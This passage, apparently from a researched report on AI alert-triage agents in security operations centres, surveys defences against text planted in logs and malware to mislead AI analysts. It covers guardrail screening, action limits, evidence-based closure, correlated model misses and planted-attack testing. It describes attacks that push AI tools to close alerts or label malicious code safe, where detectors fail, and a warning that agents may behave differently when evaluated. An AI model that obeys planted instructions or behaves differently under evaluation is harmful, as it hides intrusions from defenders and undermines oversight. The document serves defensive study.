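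In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined input filtering, stricter instructions to the model and checks on its output. They tested three production models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained planted text. The combination cut successful attacks by 90.4% but left a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

### Screening inputs: the October 2026 guardrail study

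Another approach is to inspect log text before the triage model reads it. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put an existing screening toolkit between a SOC's AI analyst and its language model. The toolkit makes a separate model call to check whether the text merely describes an attack or contains instructions to the AI. If the check finds instructions, the toolkit blocks the request before the text reaches the main model.

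The researchers tested the guardrail on 200 log records with planted text and 1,000 harmless log lines. When asked to identify planted text, the model recognised 50 of the 200 records (25.0%) without the guardrail and 189 (94.5%) with it. The guardrail wrongly blocked one harmless line (0.1%).

Detection improved greatly, but the study didn't measure how many false closures this would prevent. A model can miss planted text without obeying it, so the 25.0% doesn't mean the other 150 records would have deceived an unprotected agent. The planted text came from general collections of prompts designed to make chatbots misbehave. Text written to get an alert closed might look more like a genuine record and be harder to detect.

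Ten of the 11 undetected records came from a single collection, and the researchers say the guardrail classified them as ambiguous rather than hostile. An attacker who found this weakness could use only text of that kind, so the 94.5% average would offer little reassurance. If many SOCs adopted the same guardrail, its weaknesses could become another shared blind spot. In this study, the guardrail and the main model also used the same underlying 14-billion-parameter model, so text that caused an error in one might well cause an error in the other.

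The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because one error in 1,000 lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. If a SOC screened 10,000 alerts a day, each with one log line, the guardrail would wrongly block about ten at the measured rate and nearly 60 at the higher one, and someone would have to review them.

Screening raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. That may be acceptable for triage, where an investigation can take a minute or more, but it is too slow for decisions such as whether to let someone log in. Using a small model as a first filter reduced the median to 0.18 seconds but also reduced detection to 58.0%. Adding a filter with fixed rules and no language model to the screening raised detection to 95.0% without more false alarms, though it barely changed the response time. The researchers did not test attacks that spread planted text over several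 log lines.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Koutidis and colleagues also limited the damage a deceived agent could do. Their agent only chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, and separate software checks the target and builds the command.

In a live test with 54 simulated alerts, the agent recommended 41 actions, of which 36 were correct. One named the wrong target, and the researchers say the software would have rejected it. In the other four, the agent recommended blocking an attacker's address when the scenario called for disabling a misused account. The list of allowed actions included blocking, so it kept the agent to a fairly safe choice but not the correct one. Every action needed a person's approval and the system sent none, so the test doesn't show how the agent would perform unsupervised.

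Such limits can stop planted text from leading to a destructive command, but an agent can still miss an attack by closing the alert, which requires no dangerous tool. To limit that risk, a SOC has to restrict which verdicts the agent can reach on its own.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested a defence of this kind. The system removes text that looks like an instruction, labels each remaining fact with its source, and asks the model to rate the alert's severity. Fixed rules can then override the rating. For instance, evidence that someone has misused a privileged account always produces the highest rating.

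They tested four models on triage cases with and without planted text. With no defence, planted text turned a correct rating into a wrong one in 19–25% of cases, depending on the model. Their system reduced this to 2–6%, compared with 8–14% for the best of three existing defences.

The paper's main measure, "attack success", shows a bigger improvement, but it counts every wrong rating, including those the model would have got wrong without the planted text. For Claude Opus 4.5 it fell by 41 percentage points, although planted text accounted for only 22 points of errors at the start. The fixed rules therefore probably corrected ordinary mistakes too. That is a benefit, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules help only with attacks whose signs somebody anticipated.

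Dai and Guerra-Manzanares also warn that a filter can delete evidence, such as a malicious address the SOC needs to block, along with planted text. The concern is reasonable, but the loss may be small with a good filter. When the task was to extract such evidence, the best existing defence outperformed their system on three of the four models.

### Text aimed at AI tools in real malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) was the first public account of malware containing text meant to mislead an AI analysing it. The malware looked like an unfinished prototype, and the text did not mislead either of the two OpenAI models the researchers tried.

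By 2026, such text was appearing in more capable malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a backdoor for Apple computers that contains text designed to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. The researchers link the backdoor to North Korea. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports text with a similar purpose in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. Neither account shows that an AI tool failed, or even that the target had one.

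The strongest evidence that text from real malware can mislead an AI comes from tests in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, a security research group. Fetterman studied 84 samples from four malware families. The best techniques steered the AI's analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can search for it and treat it as a sign of malware. But the guardrail study suggests they won't always recognise it.

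Text that makes an AI refuse to analyse a file helps the attacker only if the SOC treats the refusal as a clean result. Zscaler recommends escalating any file that a scanner refuses to analyse. This rule adds little work when refusals are rare, and it works even if nobody knows why the scanner refused.

All these cases involve tools that analyse files, not agents that triage alerts. A triage agent might still repeat the error if it relied on such a tool's verdict.

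The closest case to attackers using one weakness against several organisations is a wave of malicious Python packages in June 2026. According to Zscaler, attackers compromised 37 files across 19 packages and included text telling AI scanners to report the code as safe. Any organisation that installed one of these packages was a possible victim. Zscaler lists a false "clean" verdict as "observed" but names no scanner that gave one. A more cautious analysis by Socket, a security company that detected the packages, says the text can disrupt scanning "in weak pipelines" (quoted by Schneier in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*).

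Attackers also copy each other. Fetterman found the text from one early sample repeated word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. One planted text can therefore reach many targets, but no case shows the same text getting attackers past AI triage at several organisations.

Successful cases may have gone unnoticed. If an AI tool clears a malicious file, the victim may discover the intrusion months later by other means and never check what the tool had read or why it cleared the file.

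## What reduces shared misses, and what does it cost?

Requiring an AI to find more evidence before it closes an alert is the best-tested way to reduce misses. In one benchmark, an agent built this way missed far fewer attack alerts but raised about one extra false alarm per 100 harmless alerts. However, if every organisation adopts the same agent, they will all share its remaining misses. To make misses less alike, a SOC needs checks that use different models, methods or evidence, but these have been tested less.

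### More evidence to close than to escalate

Suppose a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as an investigation. An AI should then close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below one in 1,000. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, an alert without further evidence is already at that limit. The AI therefore needs evidence that the activity is harmless before closing the alert, and a search that finds nothing may not provide it.

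AIDA, the agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed, applies this principle in five steps:

1. An investigator, which is an LLM, reads the alert and chooses a search. Ordinary software runs the search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
2. After at most five searches, the investigator must propose a verdict and cite its evidence.
3. A critic sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, and for missing information that could change it.
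4. A judge weighs the verdict against the criticism. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may close only on evidence that the activity is harmless, or after a search thorough enough to justify closing.
5. If something important is missing, the judge can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

On the 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The best of the five simpler approaches missed 91 with the same model. False alarms rose from one with that approach to 12 with AIDA, or 1.2% of the harmless alerts. In a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, that rate would produce about 117 false alarms a day. At 12 minutes each, they would take analysts 23 hours.

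AIDA also cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.016 for the simplest approach. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is roughly $400,000 a year instead of $58,000, although a newer model might be cheaper.

The critic and judge account for much of that cost, but they don't seem to be why AIDA misses so few attacks. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, all of them false alarms, and never ordered a second round of searches. The researchers also ran AIDA with some roles removed on 300 alerts, 54 of which came from the attack. The counts below are calculated from the scores they report.

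| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Text processed per alert (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and critic | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the processing. It probably did well because it searched well. Only ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the simpler approaches. AIDA also made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. A SOC with little money might therefore require thorough searches and leave out the debate, if it can tolerate a few more false alarms.

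The 3.1% is probably optimistic, because the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. In this first scenario, AIDA also missed one of the two alerts from the stage in which the intruder gained administrator rights. In a second scenario from the same family of recordings, it missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. That is encouraging, but with so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as 25%.

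The procedure also needs a capable model. AIDA missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 21 with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B.

In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX compromise to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. But more evidence of the usual kind would not have helped in that case, because the app had a valid signature and a clean VirusTotal result, and an agent could have accepted both as evidence that it was harmless.

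### Checks that fail in different ways

A second check helps most when it doesn't depend on whatever misled the first. Ghanem warns that buying from a second supplier removes only some of the shared misses. Some other kinds of check remove more.

| Second check | What it no longer shares with the first | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from another supplier | Instructions, search methods, the supplier's own training | Base model, public training data, the SOC's logs |
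| Another base model in the same agent | Base model | Instructions, searches, public training data, logs |
| Fixed rule | Everything learned from training data | Logs |
| Analyst who has not seen the verdict | Base model, the AI's reasoning | Logs, reputation databases, threat reports |

Changing only the base model may be the weakest of these options. GPT-4.1 and Qwen shared most of their misses when they ran inside AIDA, so a second agent that searches differently would probably help more. Rechecking closures would roughly double the AI bill, because the second agent has to process nearly every alert. The agent would also raise false alarms of its own, and could add up to about 115 a day in the 10,000-alert SOC if it were as accurate as AIDA.

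A fixed rule might send every alert about a new administrator account to an analyst, regardless of the AI's verdict. Text that an attacker plants in a log can't change the rule's decision. In the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, only a minority of detected attacks depended on the model's verdict in a design with such rules.

Fixed rules cover only what their writers anticipated, and analysts spend time on the routine activity that the rules flag. Rules that matched 3% of 10,000 daily alerts would send analysts 300 alerts a day, which would take 60 hours to review at 12 minutes each. If many organisations copy the same rules, they will also share the gaps in those rules.

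A person can be a good second check only if the SOC protects their independence. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed far more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared than those who didn't. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A SOC should also mix closed alerts with escalated ones so that reviewers can't guess the verdict.

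Independent review of every closure is practical only for the few kinds of alert where attacks are common among the closures. In the earlier phishing example, rereading all 880 closed emails at the control group's pace would catch about 20 attacks and take about 14 hours, plus the time to resolve false alarms. If one closure in 19,000 comes from an attack and each review takes 12 minutes, analysts would spend about 3,800 hours on review for each attack among the closures.

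### Limits on what the AI may close

Many systems let the AI close an alert only when its confidence is above a set threshold. CrowdStrike's results show that such a threshold can stop meeting its target within a week.

McDonnell and colleagues tested this kind of limit on their two network classifiers. The system sent a record to a person when both classifiers labeled it normal but their combined probabilities left some doubt. This applied to 6.8% of records and, assuming the person was always right, reduced dangerously low severity ratings from 2.18% to 1.70% of all records, so most of these errors remained.

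Confidence limits catch errors that leave some sign of doubt, but AIDA's results suggest that a blind spot may leave none. AIDA's critic scores the strength of each challenge from 0 to 1, and the score was 0.2 or lower on every verdict that the judge upheld, including all seven missed attacks. A rule that sent strongly challenged verdicts to an analyst would have caught none of those attacks.

A SOC can instead set limits by the value of the system at stake, for example by letting the AI close alerts about student laptops but not about the payroll server. This doesn't lower the miss rate on the laptops, but people still make some of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends human approval wherever an error would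 have serious consequences, and says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

Ghanem also considers how easily someone can undo an action, and would let AI rank alerts with full autonomy because ranking changes nothing on the network. That underestimates the risk in an overloaded SOC, where nobody reads the lowest-ranked alerts. Closing an alert carries a similar risk, because anyone can reopen it but nobody will without a reason to look.

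Limits based on a system's value may not cover the start of an attack, because intruders often enter through an unimportant machine and then move to a valuable one. The AI might close the early alerts, leaving analysts to catch the attack at a later, more dangerous stage. The analysts' workload depends on how many systems the limit covers. If 5% of 10,000 daily alerts involve those systems, analysts must handle 500 a day. No published study appears to have measured how much harm such a limit prevents.

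### How can a SOC find out what its AI misses?

The obvious method is to recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but the sample has to be very large. The SOC described earlier closes 9,491 alerts a day, about one in 19,000 of them wrongly. The chance of finding at least one wrong closure among *n* rechecked alerts is 1 − (1 − 1/19,000)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 57,000, which is six days of closures and would take more than 11,000 hours to recheck at 12 minutes each. If the reviewers miss 17% of attacks, as the control group in the Microsoft trial did, *n* rises to about 69,000.

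In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of closures that followed only empty searches were wrong, roughly twice the rate for other closures. Auditing these closures first would find misses faster, but a SOC would still need tens of thousands of reviews.

Planting known attacks is far more efficient than searching through thousands of harmless closures for a miss, because every planted attack tests the miss rate directly. The SOC, or a tester it hires, carries out a harmless imitation of an attack or replays the logs of a real one, then checks whether triage closes the resulting alerts. If the true miss rate is 5%, 59 planted attacks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

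The same attacks can show whether two systems share misses. Suppose a SOC plants 200 attacks and each system misses ten. If the misses were independent, the systems would share about 0.5 misses on average, so four or more shared misses would be strong evidence of a common weakness. Ghanem recommends reporting results separately for each kind of attack and repeating the test whenever either system's model changes. He also advises keeping the test attacks secret and replacing them regularly, because an attacker who knew them could work around them.

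Triaging 200 planted attacks by hand would take only 40 hours at 12 minutes each. Engineers will probably spend much longer building realistic attacks. They also have to keep the planted alerts out of the records that later models learn from.

The main weakness of planted attacks is that they cover only what somebody has thought of. Fifty-nine copies of one scan are much weaker evidence than 59 different attacks. If every supplier tests against the same public list, they may all fix the weaknesses it covers and miss the same others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that AI agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so planted attacks should look like ordinary activity.

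Whenever a SOC discovers an attack through a user report or threat hunting, it can partly fill this gap by checking whether triage had closed any related alerts. The check takes little effort and can reveal misses that nobody thought to test for, but it works only for attacks that someone eventually finds.

### Should people review every AI warning?

Analysts who review every warning have less time to check closures. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) argue in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* that reviewing every warning is not the best use of limited staff time. They simulated a system with three detection tools in which analysts review some warnings and software acts automatically on the rest.

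| Warnings that analysts review | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Detection falls because the simulated analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of the attacks they review, while automatic action on a warning always succeeds. Under those assumptions, human review can only reduce the number of attacks caught. The researchers acknowledge that the case for more review would be stronger if the automatic response were less reliable.

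The paper's formulas don't, on their own, support its conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Detections and false alarms both fall linearly as review increases, so with fixed costs the best choice is either as much review as staff can manage or none. With the simulation's numbers, and ignoring staff costs, full review is better than none unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as acting on a false alarm.

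The simulation uses invented detection tools and no data from a working SOC. It also covers only alerts that the AI flags. Reviewing alerts that the AI has closed has the opposite effect on detection, because it can only increase the number of attacks caught.

Analysts may not need to approve an automated response to a warning in advance if it is quick and easy to undo, such as blocking an address for an hour. They should be cautious about spending all the time this saves on reviewing closed alerts, though, because in the SOC that closes 9,491 alerts a day, about one escalated alert in 54 comes from an attack, compared with one closed alert in 19,000.

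### What buyers can ask suppliers to disclose

A buyer can't judge shared misses from a supplier's accuracy figure. More useful requests include:

- The base model behind the product, with notice before it changes.
- The miss rate for each kind of attack, together with the share of harmless alerts escalated and a description of the test.
- The verdict on every test alert, so that the buyer can compare misses with those of another product.
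- The evidence an agent must find before it closes an alert, and what it does when a search returns nothing.
- A record of the searches behind each closure.
- Whether closures that nobody checked become training data.
- Permission to plant attacks, and prompt notice when another customer discovers a miss.

Suppliers could reasonably ask for confidentiality, since a list of missed attacks would be valuable to an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners already advise buyers of AI agents to consult guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. A bill of materials that named the base model would help a SOC avoid buying the same model twice under different names.

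### Official guidance on AI in security operations

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US standards agency NIST, list sifting alerts among AI's useful roles in security operations. They say that human review should supplement the AI's work and that analysts should check how it classifies incidents.

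In the draft, Megas and colleagues also note that many defence tools rely on other companies' AI services, and they advise SOCs to monitor those services and coordinate with the providers during an incident. They give high priority to backup measures such as combining several models or switching to a trusted version when one fails. But they point out that earlier versions of a model may have the same flaw, in which case switching back would not remove the blind spot.

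The five-country guidance covers AI agents in general and is more cautious. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to make them stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. By that standard, it would be hard to justify letting an agent close alerts about important systems without review.

Some of the agencies' advice could give false reassurance about shared misses. They recommend redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but they don't specify that the agents should use different models or gather evidence separately. Even McDonnell and colleagues' two quite different classifiers often agreed on dangerous errors, and copies of one LLM would probably do so more often.

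The guidance discusses compromised components from outside suppliers at length, but not the risk of many organisations depending on the same base model. A SOC can ask its supplier which model it uses, but can't easily find out how many other organisations rely on that model. A regulator or industry body could collect that information from suppliers.
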